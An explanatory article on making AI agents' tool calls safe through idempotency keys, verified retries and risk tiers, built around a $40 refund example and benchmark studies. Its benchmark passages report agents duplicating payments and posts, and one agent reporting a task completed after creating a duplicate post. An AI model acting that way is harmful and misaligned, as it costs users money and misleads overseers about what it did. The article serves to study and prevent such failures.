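# Idempotency keys and risk tiers for AI agents' tool calls

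## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by acting on other software. The model only produces text, so to send an email, refund a customer or delete a record, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for software to run a named function with given arguments. A second program, called the harness, sends the tool calls, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle. Some tool calls only read information. Others, called writes, have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, such as a charge, a message or a deletion.

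Two controls limit the harm from tool calls that write data. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice. Risk tiers rank tools, or individual calls, by the damage they could do and determine which ones the agent may run without approval. For a refund, the key helps prevent the service from paying the customer twice if the agent repeats the request, while the risk tier determines whether the agent needs approval to issue it.

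### One refund, step by step

A customer tells an online shop that one of the three lamps in her $120 order arrived broken, and asks for a refund for that lamp. The shop's customer-support agent has tools that look up orders, refund card payments and send messages. The right outcome is a single partial refund of $40.

The harness sends the model the customer's message and a description of each tool. The model first looks up the order, which only reads data. It then writes a call to a function such as `refund_payment`, with the identifier of the original charge and the amount of $40. No money has moved yet. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, the model never runs anything itself. It receives the tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code.

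Next the harness extracts the function's name and arguments from the model's response and passes them on. Many harnesses do this over the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, each request is self-contained, so a tool call over the web is one HTTP message containing the function's name and arguments. A tool wrapper, a small piece of code at the receiving end, translates the call into the format of the payment company's interface and sends another request there.

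The payment service checks the charge, records a refund of $40 and starts moving the money. It returns a refund number and a status through the wrapper to the harness. The harness appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then either calls another tool or tells the customer that her $40 is on its way.

Whether this call may run depends on the customer's claim, the shop's refund policy and how much authority the shop has given the agent. Whether it has already run is a separate question that depends only on the history of earlier requests. A proper refund can have gone out five minutes ago, and a new request can be for a refund that no employee would have agreed to.

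### Why a timeout does not mean failure

If no reply arrives within a set time, such as ten seconds, the harness stops waiting and returns a timeout error to the model. The error shows only that the time ran out. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an Amazon Builders' Library article on the company's engineering practice, warns that a call may have had side effects even if it timed out or failed. Timeouts also happen in healthy systems. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit at the delay that 99.9% of replies stay within, so one call in a thousand times out merely because it was slow.

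*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes two channels that do not match in such cases: the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. The paper defines a tool as atomic if and only if r ≡ (S → S′), where r is the reply and S and S′ are the true states of the world before and after the call. An atomic tool's reply therefore shows exactly what changed. A refund sent over a network is not atomic, because several different sequences of events can produce the same timeout.

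When a $40 payment request times out, it may never have reached the payment service, or it may have failed there before doing anything. Both cases are harmless. In a lost acknowledgement, the service paid the $40 but its reply never arrived. In a late commit, the request is still in progress when the harness gives up. It may be waiting in a queue at the payment company, and the $40 goes out a minute or an hour later.

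A message queue can deliver the same tool call twice even when no timeout occurs, because many queues guarantee only that a message will arrive at least once. If a refund request arrives twice, the payment service issues two refunds while the harness receives an ordinary success message, so nothing alerts anyone to the duplicate.

Partial completion can occur when one call performs several steps. Suppose `refund_payment` is meant to pay the $40, mark the order as refunded and email a receipt, but the wrapper crashes after the payment. Repeating the whole call to finish the other steps would pay the customer again. Doing nothing is also unsafe, because the order will still look unrefunded to the next person who opens it. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a tool may even return a success code after applying only some of the intended changes.

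| What happened | What the harness receives | Paid when the harness stops waiting | Final total if the harness sends the call again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request never took effect | Timeout | $0 | $40 |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | $40 | $80 |
| Late commit | Timeout | $0, with $40 still to come | $80 |
| Redelivery | Success | $80 | No reason to resend; $80 stands |
| Partial completion, payment made | Timeout, error or success | $40 | $80 |

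The totals assume that each resent call takes effect once and that no key protects it. The main difficulty is that the harness receives the same thing in each of the first three rows. Li (2026) formally defines this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*. Two hidden outcomes s and s′ are observation-equivalent for a response o if the response is equally likely under both, P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and every query made before the effect becomes visible also returns the same result under both. A timeout-recovery policy therefore cannot depend on which outcome occurred. It can only gather more evidence or choose an action that is safe under all of these outcomes.

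Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) explain in *RetryBench* that a retry completes the task if the original call failed, but creates a duplicate if the call is still running or has finished without the agent knowing. Never retrying prevents the duplicates that give customers $80, but leaves other customers with nothing. The goal is exactly-once execution, in which the intended effect happens one time.

Explicit error messages can mislead in the same way. In a test task from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the agent received a code 500, which reports a server fault. It would have received the same code if the payment had failed. In one run the agent checked its list of payments, found the $200 and went on to the other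 seven people. In another it paid Alex again, for a total of $400. The extra payment emptied the Venmo balance, and the last coworker's money came from the user's card.

Some writes are safe to repeat. Setting an alarm's snooze to ten minutes has the same effect whether it happens once or five times, and engineers call such an operation idempotent. Li's simulated billing service treats its refund as naturally idempotent, which makes sense where a refund cancels a whole charge, because nothing is left to cancel again. The lamp refund isn't idempotent, because the first $40 refund leaves $80 on the charge, and a second identical request looks to the payment service like a legitimate refund for a second lamp.

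The harness also cannot reliably cancel a request it has sent. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that a sender cancel a request once its timeout expires and stop waiting. Over the web, closing the connection on which the reply would arrive counts as cancelling. But the cancellation may reach the server after the work is complete, and the server may ignore it in that case or if the request cannot be cancelled. The specification also advises clients to ignore any response that arrives after cancellation, so a client that follows this advice will miss a confirmation of the refund that arrives one second late.

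### Where repeats come from

Retrying is usually a sensible response to a brief fault, so programmers have built retries into many places. The refund can be retried in at least four. The HTTP client, the library that sends the wrapper's request to the payment service, often retries by default. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds automatic retries into the software kits it gives developers. The wrapper's author may have added a loop that tries the payment service again after an error. The harness may rerun a tool that timed out. The model may also write the refund call again after the word "timeout" appears in the conversation.

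Typically, no layer has a record of the attempts made by the layers below it. If the HTTP client sends a $40 refund request three times because the first two replies are lost, the wrapper receives one success and the harness passes it on. The conversation then shows a single $40 refund although $120 has gone out, so the model sees no problem to investigate.

Because the layers are nested, their attempts multiply. If the HTTP client, the wrapper and the harness each make up to three attempts, each harness attempt can trigger three by the wrapper, and each of those can trigger three by the HTTP client. A single refund call can therefore reach the payment service 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times, or 81 times if the model also makes three attempts. In the Amazon article's five-layer example, the same multiplication puts 243 times the normal load on a database. A setting of "three retries" often means one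 original attempt and three more, and with four attempts per layer, three layers can produce 64 requests.

These worst cases occur only when every attempt appears to fail, and they are avoidable in principle. The article recommends retrying at a single point in the stack and says that calls with side effects are not safe to retry unless the interface makes them idempotent. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* likewise recommends adding retries for idempotent services. A general-purpose HTTP library cannot check whether a service is idempotent, and it handles a refund and a weather lookup as the same kind of message.

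MCP adds its own source of repeated calls. Earlier revisions let a client resume a broken reply stream, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes that feature. When a stream breaks now, the request in progress is lost, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new ID. The server therefore cannot use the request ID to match the second refund request to the first. In May 2026, before this revision, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US signals-intelligence agency, noted that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. Whoever builds the client must handle it, and the agency warned that implementers may do so badly or overlook it entirely.

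How many duplicates should a shop expect? Take 1,000 refunds, and suppose that every attempt takes effect, that each reply has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, and that the caller retries until a reply arrives. The first round loses about ten replies and so causes ten extra refunds. Those ten lose 0.1 of a reply on average, which adds another 0.1 of a refund, and so on. With a loss rate of p, the expected number of extra refunds per intended refund is

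p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p) = 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101,

or about ten extra refunds per 1,000, worth roughly $404. If 0.1% of replies go missing, the rate that Amazon's article gives as an example for false timeouts, the same formula yields about one.

Losses can come in clusters, even if a shop might accept either average figure as a business expense. The formula assumes that replies are lost independently, but a faulty network device can drop every reply for several minutes. During that time, each refund goes through every attempt that its layers allow. Payment services normally refuse to refund more than the original charge, so the customer who ordered the lamp could receive at most $120, which is $80 more than she should. An email to a customer list or a transfer from the shop's bank account has no comparable limit.

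### A call that should not run even once

In all the duplicates above, the agent was right to make the first refund. But a call can also be sent, received and carried out exactly once and still be wrong. The customer may already have received a replacement lamp, the message may come from a stranger who has got hold of an order number, or the model may refund the full $120 for one broken item. No error appears in these cases, and an idempotency key offers no protection because the harmful request isn't a repeat. The agent lacked the authority to make this refund alone, since the shop would have wanted an employee to look at it before the money moved. MCP does not supply that check. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and notes that while many implementations ask a user to confirm an action, some have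 no way to codify such approvals. The check therefore has to sit in code outside the model, in a gate that uses risk tiers to decide whether to run a proposed call, hold it for a person's approval or refuse it.

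## How does an idempotency key make a retry safe?

The lamp customer can end up with $80 because a retry of her refund request looks exactly like a request for a second refund. An idempotency key distinguishes the two. It is a string of characters that the sender attaches to the original request and to every retry. A refund for another lamp gets a different string. *Idempotent requests*, a page in the payment company Stripe's developer documentation, suggests a long random string and allows up to 255 characters.

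Idempotency keys predate AI agents, and Li calls them a decades-old remedy. Engineers came to handle ambiguous timeouts by building protection against repeats into the service's interface. Li cites Pat Helland's 2012 article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* and Malcolm Featonby's 2020 article *Making Retries Safe with Idempotent APIs*, among others, for this practice.

An idempotency key makes a retry safe only through what the service does when it receives the key. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, says that a client cannot assume a server will act on a key unless this is known in advance.

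### What the service does with a key

Suppose the $40 refund request arrives under a key, K1 for short. A service that supports keys works through these steps:

1. It tries to create a record for K1 with the status "in progress". The record also holds a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum that the service computes from the arguments.
2. If the record is new, the service pays the $40.
3. It adds its reply, including the refund number, to the record and changes the status to "complete".
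4. It sends the reply to the caller.

If step 1 finds an existing record for K1, the service pays nothing and compares the two fingerprints. If they match and the record is complete, the service returns the saved reply, which contains the refund number the caller should have received the first time.

Step 1 has to be a single indivisible operation in the service's database. If the service first looks for K1 and creates the record a moment later, two copies of the request that arrive five milliseconds apart can both find nothing and both pay. To prevent this, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guide for teams that build agents, recommends a conditional write, a database command that creates a record only if none exists. The write prevents a double payment only if it comes before the payment. However, the guide describes an order in which the service looks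 for an earlier result, runs the operation if it finds none, and then records the result. If two copies run at the same time in that order, the conditional write blocks the second record, but the second $40 may already have gone out.

A repeat can also arrive while the service is still working on the original and has no reply to return yet. Jena and Dalal recommend that the service answer with code 409, which reports a conflict. The caller then only needs to wait and send the same request again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives the same instruction and warns that using a new key at this point can start a second operation.

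The fingerprint lets the service refuse a request that reuses a key with different arguments. If a bug in the harness attached K1 to a later refund of $120, a service without fingerprints would find K1 complete and return the saved success message for $40. The model might then tell the customer that $120 is on its way. Jena and Dalal use code 422 for this kind of refusal, and Stripe returns an `idempotency_error` if the arguments or the endpoint (the part of the interface that the request addresses) differ from the original.

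Jena and Dalal allow the fingerprint to be a checksum of the whole request or of selected fields. The choice rarely matters for an ordinary program, which usually retries with an identical request. But a language model may rewrite the call after a timeout, for example by changing the reason for a refund from "lamp arrived broken" to "broken on arrival". A checksum of the whole request would make the service reject this harmless repeat. Including only the charge and the amount would avoid the rejection, but the service would then also miss a real change in any other field.

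The service also has to keep different clients' keys separate. Jena and Dalal warn that if keys are easy to guess, an attacker could submit other clients' keys and read their saved replies. They recommend that the service look up each key together with something about the client that only the service knows. Stripe advises against putting email addresses or other personal data in a key.

### The $40 refund by the clock

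In the following timelines, the harness waits ten seconds for a reply, then resends the request two seconds later. The first timeline shows a lost acknowledgement.

| Time | Without a key | With key K1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Harness requests the refund | Harness requests the refund under K1 |
| 14:00:01 | Service pays $40, but its reply never arrives | Service records K1, pays $40 and saves its reply, which never arrives |
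| 14:00:10 | Harness stops waiting | Harness stops waiting |
| 14:00:12 | Harness sends the request again | Harness sends the request again under K1 |
| 14:00:13 | Service pays another $40 and reports success | Service finds K1 complete and returns the saved reply |
| Total paid | $80 | $40 |

In a late commit, the service accepts the request but carries it out after a delay, which Li fixes at 90 seconds in simulations.

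| Time | Without a key | With key K1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Harness requests the refund | Harness requests the refund under K1 |
| 14:00:01 | Request joins a queue inside the service | Service records K1 as in progress, and the request joins the queue |
| 14:00:10 | Harness stops waiting | Harness stops waiting |
| 14:00:12 | Harness sends the request again | Harness sends the request again under K1 |
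| 14:00:13 | Service pays $40 and reports success | Service returns code 409 because K1 is in progress |
| 14:01:30 | The original request leaves the queue, and the service pays another $40 | The original request leaves the queue, and the service pays $40 |
| 14:01:42 | The harness has no reason to check | Harness sends the request again under K1 and receives the saved reply |
| Total paid | $80 | $40 |

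The retry can also reach the key check before the original request does. If the original is waiting in a queue in front of the check, the service has no record of K1 when the retry arrives at 14:00:13, so it creates one and pays the $40. When the original reaches the check at 14:01:30, the service finds K1 complete and does not pay again. It sends its reply to a connection that the harness has already closed, which does no harm. The order of the two requests doesn't matter as long as both carry K1.

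### Why one key gives exactly one refund

Li's general proposition concerns a service that acts at most once on each key, answers any repeat with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If a caller keeps sending the request under one key until it receives an acknowledgement, the request takes effect exactly once. This holds in every case Li considers, whether the original request never ran, ran but lost its reply, ran late, ran partially, or reached the service twice.

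The customer receives exactly one $40 refund for the lamp. Every copy of the request carries K1, including the delayed original and any copy that a message queue delivers again, and the service executes K1 at most once, so the customer receives at most one refund. The harness keeps sending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, which the service sends only after it has made the refund, so the customer receives at least one.

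The harness still cannot determine which of these cases applies, but it no longer needs to, because resending the request under K1 is correct in all of them.

The condition on batches covers calls that are only partly completed. Suppose the shop recalls the lamp, and the harness requests refunds for eight customers in one call under one key. If the service stops after three payments, a retry has to continue with the fourth customer. A service that started over would pay three customers twice, and one that marked the key complete after the crash would leave five unpaid.

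The proof sets no limit on how long the retries take. During an outage the harness may have to keep retrying for hours, and the proof depends on the service still having its record of K1 when the last retry arrives.

### What the proof takes for granted

Services delete old keys to keep their databases from growing, and they treat a request with a deleted key as new. The time before deletion varies widely. Nuvei, a payment company, keeps keys for 15 minutes on one of its interfaces, according to its *Idempotency support*. Chargebee, which sells subscription-billing software, keeps them for 30 minutes. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in API v1, its older interface, which still contains most of its endpoints. In the newer API v2, it keeps them for 30 days, according to its *API v2 overview*.

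Li's second type of simulated late commit gives a sense of how a short window can fail. Here the delay ranges from 40 seconds to two hours (7,200 seconds), spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that such a delay is longer than a window of w seconds is

P(delay > w) = ln(7200 / w) / ln(7200 / 40),

or about 40% for a fifteen-minute window and 27% for a 30-minute one. If a retry has overtaken the original and paid the $40, an original that emerges after the window has closed finds no record of K1 and pays again. Li chose this distribution for the simulation, so the percentages do not estimate the risk at any real company.

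Agents can also outlast a window on their own. Suppose the support agent sends the refund at 17:00 on a Friday, the reply never arrives, and the server that runs the harness crashes. An employee restarts it at 9:00 on Monday, and the harness resumes the task 64 hours after the first request. Under API v1 the key may no longer exist, so the retry might return the old refund or create a new one. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened some other way. Under API v2 the same retry would be safe.

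The first attempt also has to carry the key. If a harness adds K1 only after a timeout, the retries won't duplicate each other, but they can still duplicate the first attempt because the service has no record linking K1 to it. Among Li's late commits, none of the 432 retries that reused the first attempt's key caused a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key. Adding the key after a timeout also doesn't help with redelivery, where there is no timeout.

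Automatic keys can give a false sense of safety. Stripe's software kits can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries. But if the shop's program calls the kit again, including after a restart, the new call can go out under a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose programs retry this way to create and store their own key and send it with every attempt.

A refund usually passes through several services, and the request to each one has to carry K1. The harness sends K1 to the shop's `refund_payment` wrapper, which sends its own request to the payment company. If the wrapper leaves K1 out of that request and its HTTP client retries after a lost reply, the payment company treats the two requests as separate refunds and pays $80. The wrapper's record for K1 still shows one successful refund, so if the harness repeats the call, it gets the saved success reply, which doesn't reveal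 the duplicate.

AWS recommends that each step pass on the parent key or a value derived from it the same way every time. The wrapper could use K1-pay for the payment and K1-receipt for the email. Separate values are often necessary. Stripe, for example, rejects a key that arrives at a different endpoint from the original. The protection ends at the first service that ignores keys. If the email provider ignores them, the customer may get two receipts for one refund.

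The last assumption is that the service doesn't crash between making the payment and recording K1. If it pays first, as in AWS's order of operations, a crash leaves the $40 payment unrecorded, and the retry causes a second payment. If it records K1 first, a crash leaves K1 "in progress" although no money has moved, and each retry gets a conflict error until someone repairs the record.

A database transaction can close the gap because it groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Munjal, in slides for a developers' conference on MCP, recommends saving the key and the effect in one transaction. This is straightforward if the effect is an entry in the same database, such as a line in the payment company's ledger. The shop's wrapper cannot include a payment at another company in its transaction, so Munjal suggests a pattern called an outbox. The wrapper saves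 K1 and an instruction to refund $40 in one transaction, and a separate program reads the instruction and keeps sending it to the payment company until it receives an acknowledgement.

The program that sends instructions from the outbox may send the same one twice after a crash, so the payment company's interface has to use a second key to detect the repeat. A chain of services is safe if each service passes a key to the next and the last one saves the key and the money movement together.

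### What payment services promise

Li's proposition requires a repeat to return the original outcome. Stripe's API v1 returns the original reply, which is a weaker guarantee because that reply may be an error. Once an endpoint has started to execute, Stripe saves the status code and body of its reply, even if it is a 500 error. If the $40 refund receives a 500 at 14:00:03, every retry under K1 receives the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key.

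Stripe describes the outcome of a request that returned a 500 as indeterminate, so the customer may or may not have her $40. Retrying under K1 won't show which, and retrying under a new key could refund her twice. Stripe recommends that the developer look up the refund, inspect the request in its dashboard and watch for webhook events, the messages that Stripe sends to a shop's server when something changes. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations and sends events for anything it creates. But it does not guarantee that it will resolve every case, and the reply saved under K1 does not change, so a refund could appear in the shop's account while every retry under K1 still returns an error. The shop can include its own identifier in the original request so that it can recognise such a refund.

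A harness that follows Li's policy literally retries until it sees a success, so it will retry a saved 500 until the key expires, and the next attempt may then make a second refund. Stripe adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true` to any saved reply, and a harness can use it to stop the loop. Stripe may also send a `Stripe-Should-Retry` header that indicates whether another attempt makes sense.

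Stripe does not save the error if a request fails before the endpoint starts to execute, for example because an argument is invalid or the caller has sent too many requests. The caller can then fix the problem and try again. To change the arguments after execution has started, the developer must first confirm that the original request did not succeed and is no longer running, and then use a new key.

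API v2 comes closer to meeting the conditions of Li's proof. When a request is repeated with the same key, Stripe re-executes only the work that failed the first time and returns an updated reply. If the work can no longer succeed, the reply explains why. A tool that issues refunds therefore needs different retry rules depending on which of the two interfaces it uses, even though both belong to Stripe and use the same header.

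Even basic error codes differ between services. PayFacto's *API 2.0*, from another payment company, uses 409 for a key reused with different arguments, and 429, which normally means "too many requests", for a request that is still running.

| What a repeated key finds | Jena and Dalal | Stripe API v1 | PayFacto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier request complete | Saved result, whether success or error | Saved status code and body | Code 200, with a header that marks the repeat |
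| Earlier request still running | Code 409 | Code 409 | Code 429 |
| Different arguments | Code 422 | `idempotency_error` | Code 409 |

A harness that responds to a 409 by waiting and sending the same request again would behave correctly with Stripe, but with PayFacto it would resend a request that can never succeed. If a request crashes and PayFacto finds its key but no recorded response, it returns a 500 and tells the caller to retry with a new key. Retrying with a new key is safe only if a missing response proves that no money moved. Stripe forbids it until the developer has resolved the outcome of the original request.

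Jena and Dalal wrote their draft to give services common rules, under the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most technical standards for the internet. Besides the codes in the table, the draft recommends a 400 error when the caller omits a key that the service requires, and it requires services to publish their expiry policy if they have one. But the draft is not a standard. Its October 2025 version was valid until 18 April 2026, and the IETF's page for the earlier version by Jena and Dalal (2023) lists the latest revision as expired. The 2023 version required a conflict error for a request that was still running, but the 2025 version only recommends one.

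The field's name varies as well. According to the draft's list of implementations, which the IETF has not verified, Stripe, Adyen and several others use the header `Idempotency-Key`. PayPal's header is `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square expects the key in the request body. A tool wrapper therefore has to use each service's name for the key and follow that service's rules.

### Do agent protocols carry keys?

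The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for an idempotency key. According to its *Tools* (2026), a tool call carries the tool's name, its arguments, a message ID that changes with every retry, and some metadata about the client and protocol version.

In March 2026, the developer MarlzRana (2026), in *wip*, proposed a change to MCP's Python software kit that would give tool calls an `idempotencyKey` field and let clients retry under the same key after a timeout. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the kit cannot include fields that the protocol's specification lacks. The maintainer said that MCP's developers had left keys for a future proposal, which nobody had yet filed. Model Context Protocol's July revision listed no key field among its changes.

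The July revision adds another reason for a client to repeat a request. A server can now pause a tool call to ask for missing information, and the client answers by sending the original request again with the information attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this resumption is a retry. If the `refund_payment` wrapper marks the order as refunded and then asks for the reason, it will mark the order again when the answer arrives. The server can attach its own state to the question, and the client returns that state with the answer so the server can recognise the continuation. The state does not help after a lost acknowledgement, because the client only gets it if the server's reply arrives.

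Tool authors can work around the missing field by making the key an ordinary argument. Munjal recommends that every tool with side effects require an `idempotency_key`. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business-software system with 85 tools. Every tool in it that writes data relies on a key from the caller, and each tool's description lists the fields that make up the key. Such tools can run behind an MCP server without any change to the protocol.

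This arrangement has to be set up separately for each tool, because the key argument has no common name and a harness cannot reliably identify which field of an unfamiliar tool, if any, is the key. MCP lets a server copy an argument into an HTTP header, but that header's name begins with `Mcp-Param-`, so the wrapper still has to move the value into the `Idempotency-Key` header that Stripe reads. Li argues for a standard key argument on every tool that is unsafe to repeat. MCP already lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but that label is only a hint, and the payment service cannot use it to recognise the second request for $40 as a repeat.

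## Can a capable model avoid duplicates by checking before it retries?

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, but an agent can still check whether a write succeeded before retrying it. After the $40 refund times out, the agent can list the refunds on the charge and resend the request only if the $40 refund is missing. This kind of query after an uncertain write is called a read-back. In experiments, the best models often make this check. It still can't fully replace keys, because a short proof shows that it can give the wrong answer however carefully a model does it.

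### The check and its three answers

Mansoor and colleagues build the check into a wrapper around the tool, so that it runs whether or not the model asks for it. They call the method verify-before-retry. The wrapper sends the request and passes on any reply that clearly reports success or failure. After a timeout or another ambiguous reply, it waits briefly and runs a verifier, a read-only query that a programmer has written for that tool. The verifier returns one of three answers:

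- **Done.** The effect is in place, so the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more.
- **Not done.** The effect is missing, so the wrapper sends the request again.
- **Unknown.** The query was inconclusive, so the wrapper waits longer and checks again.

When the wrapper reaches its limit on attempts, it reports failure, even if the refund's status is still unknown. The refund then looks to the model like one that failed, so the model may call the tool again.

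The verifier needs an exact definition of "done". Mansoor and colleagues write it as a function C(S′) of the state of the world after the call, which equals 1 only if every expected effect is fully in place. For an invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A verifier that checked only for a row would accept a half-written invoice. For the lamp refund, the condition "this charge has a $40 refund" is too loose. If the customer received $40 for another lamp last week, the verifier would return "done" while the shop still owed her money. Software cannot work out these conditions from a tool's interface, so someone has to write them for each tool.

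"Not done" is the risky answer, because an empty refund list fits three different states. Liu and colleagues score each recovery decision by replaying it in all three. Applied to the lamp refund, their scheme gives these totals:

| What lies behind the empty list | Retry without a key | No retry |
|---|---|---|
| The request failed for good | $40 | $0 |
| The request is still in progress | $80 | $40 |
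| The service paid, but the list is out of date | $80 | $40 |

### A small test of the method

*UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents recover from faults. In five workflows with neither idempotency keys nor database constraints, retrying after a lost acknowledgement without checking first produced a duplicate in all 400 trials. A sixth workflow, a database migration, produced no duplicates because the database rejected a second copy of the same entry.

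Mansoor and colleagues compared their wrapper with unchecked retries in 300 runs, using simulated tools and one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three rates. At the highest, 35% of calls timed out after dispatch, 25% had effects that were slow to appear, 15% succeeded only in part, and 10% ran into a conflicting change. They ran each combination of task, fault rate and method 25 times, with the same sequence of faults for both methods.

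At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. Success in the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 25 runs each. At the two lower fault rates, the customer task's fall in duplicates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

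The comparison favours the wrapper, though. The unchecked agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, while the wrapper checked and attached keys. The fall to 20% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of checking, and it is little evidence of how a model behaves when it isn't told to retry blindly.

A separate experiment on the customer task, at the middle fault rate, took the method apart:

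| Method | Task success | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, and retry if not done | about 72% | about 28% |
| Check, and never retry | about 80% | about 20% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. Mansoor and colleagues explain that a retry can repair a real failure but can also duplicate the action or fail in a new way. A gap of eight points on one task is too small to show that retries do harm, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from requests the wrapper did not send.

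### Nine models and a record of every effect

Li, a researcher at Microsoft, ran a much larger experiment to find out whether protection against duplicates has to be in the model, the harness or the tool contract. A tool contract is what a tool guarantees its callers, such as whether it takes a key and how soon its effects become visible. The experiment uses LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Their contracts differ, as those of real services do. Customer charges and one social platform accept keys, the Sent folder for email can be two minutes behind, and one social platform has no way to list posts.

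The agent works through tasks such as announcing a software release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. It can wait, which advances a simulated clock. It can also ask a simulated operator, who checks the actual outcome of every failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, it files a report with a status and a list of any operations whose outcome it considers uncertain.

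LIMBO has twelve kinds of fault. Four give the agent a timeout: a request that never ran, a lost acknowledgement, a commit after 90 seconds, and a commit after an unpredictable delay. Two return a server error (code 500), one where the write took effect and one where it didn't. Another stops a batch halfway, and another delivers a request twice. The remaining four are plain errors, such as an outage or a rate limit, in which nothing has happened. The simulator attaches each fault to a particular write, so every model is tested with the same fault at the same point.

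A program then grades the episode against a ledger of every effect that took place. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who got a refund for a double charge still paid twice for a while. Li ran 25,930 episodes in all, with nine models and four harnesses, three of them production software. The main experiment accounts for 7,484 of these. It gave the following rates of duplicates for six frontier models, the most capable of the group, and two weaker ones:

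| Fault | What the agent receives | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the effect | Code 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, 90 seconds | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | 74% | 75% |

Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its episodes. Each percentage is a share of the episodes in which the fault occurred, so the table does not show how often a shop would encounter these faults. The services are simulated. The work is a single-author preprint (a paper released before peer review), and Li had not yet released its code and data. There are only twelve task templates, so the margins of error are wide. For example, the late-commit rate for GPT-6 Astra is 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 42%.

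Still, the difference between the rows is far larger than those margins. After a lost acknowledgement, a frontier model typically checks whether the request took effect, sees that it did and moves on. It doesn't keep its duplicate rate low by avoiding retries. When a timed-out or failed request had never run, the agents in the main experiment finished the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in only 0.6%.

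Checking before a retry fails when the original call takes effect after the check. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a release on the simulated LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The original post went up 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

The agents' longer waits before retrying did not prevent duplicates. In 123 late-commit episodes the agent waited at least a minute before sending again, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. Nearly all involved a list that updates late, and the agents waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error. Suppose an email times out at 14:00:10. The agent waits two minutes, because the Sent folder can be two minutes behind, and checks at 14:02:10. But the email only goes out at 14:01:30, so it may not appear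 in the folder until 14:03:30, 80 seconds after the check.

Under redelivery, no error appears, so nothing prompts a check. All eight models had duplicates in 74% or 75% of these episodes, as one would expect if the outcome depends on whether the particular write is idempotent and hardly at all on the model's choices.

A model's judgement does make some difference with late commits. Among frontier models, the duplicate rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.7. But models avoided duplicates by not retrying the write. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra encountered the same LinkedIn fault, looked for the post, and turned to the operator instead of publishing again. Across all models, 84 late-commit episodes had no second attempt, and in 99% of them the effect happened exactly once.

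Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates each factor accounts for. For faults where an immediate read-back can show whether the call took effect, the model accounts for 53% and the contract for 30%. For the other faults, the contract accounts for 81% and the model for 8%. Li introduced this split after preregistering the study. The preregistered analysis, planned before data collection, pooled all these faults and attributed 36% to the contract, 9% to the model and 56% to the type of fault. The split is easier to interpret, but it deserves less weight than a prediction made in advance.

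### Do capable models always check?

The 0.5% figure comes from favourable conditions, because every task in the main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the share of episodes with duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models rose from 4% to 7%.

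*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, the source of the earlier double $200 payment example, reports less reassuring results. It tested 16 models on tasks in simulated everyday apps, with the same ambiguous 500 error. The agents mishandled the error in 49.7% of runs. That figure overstates the damage because it includes unchecked retries that did no harm. The app refused the repeat in 51.2% of the mishandled runs, and the action took effect twice in 41.3% of them, so about one in five of all runs had a duplicate.

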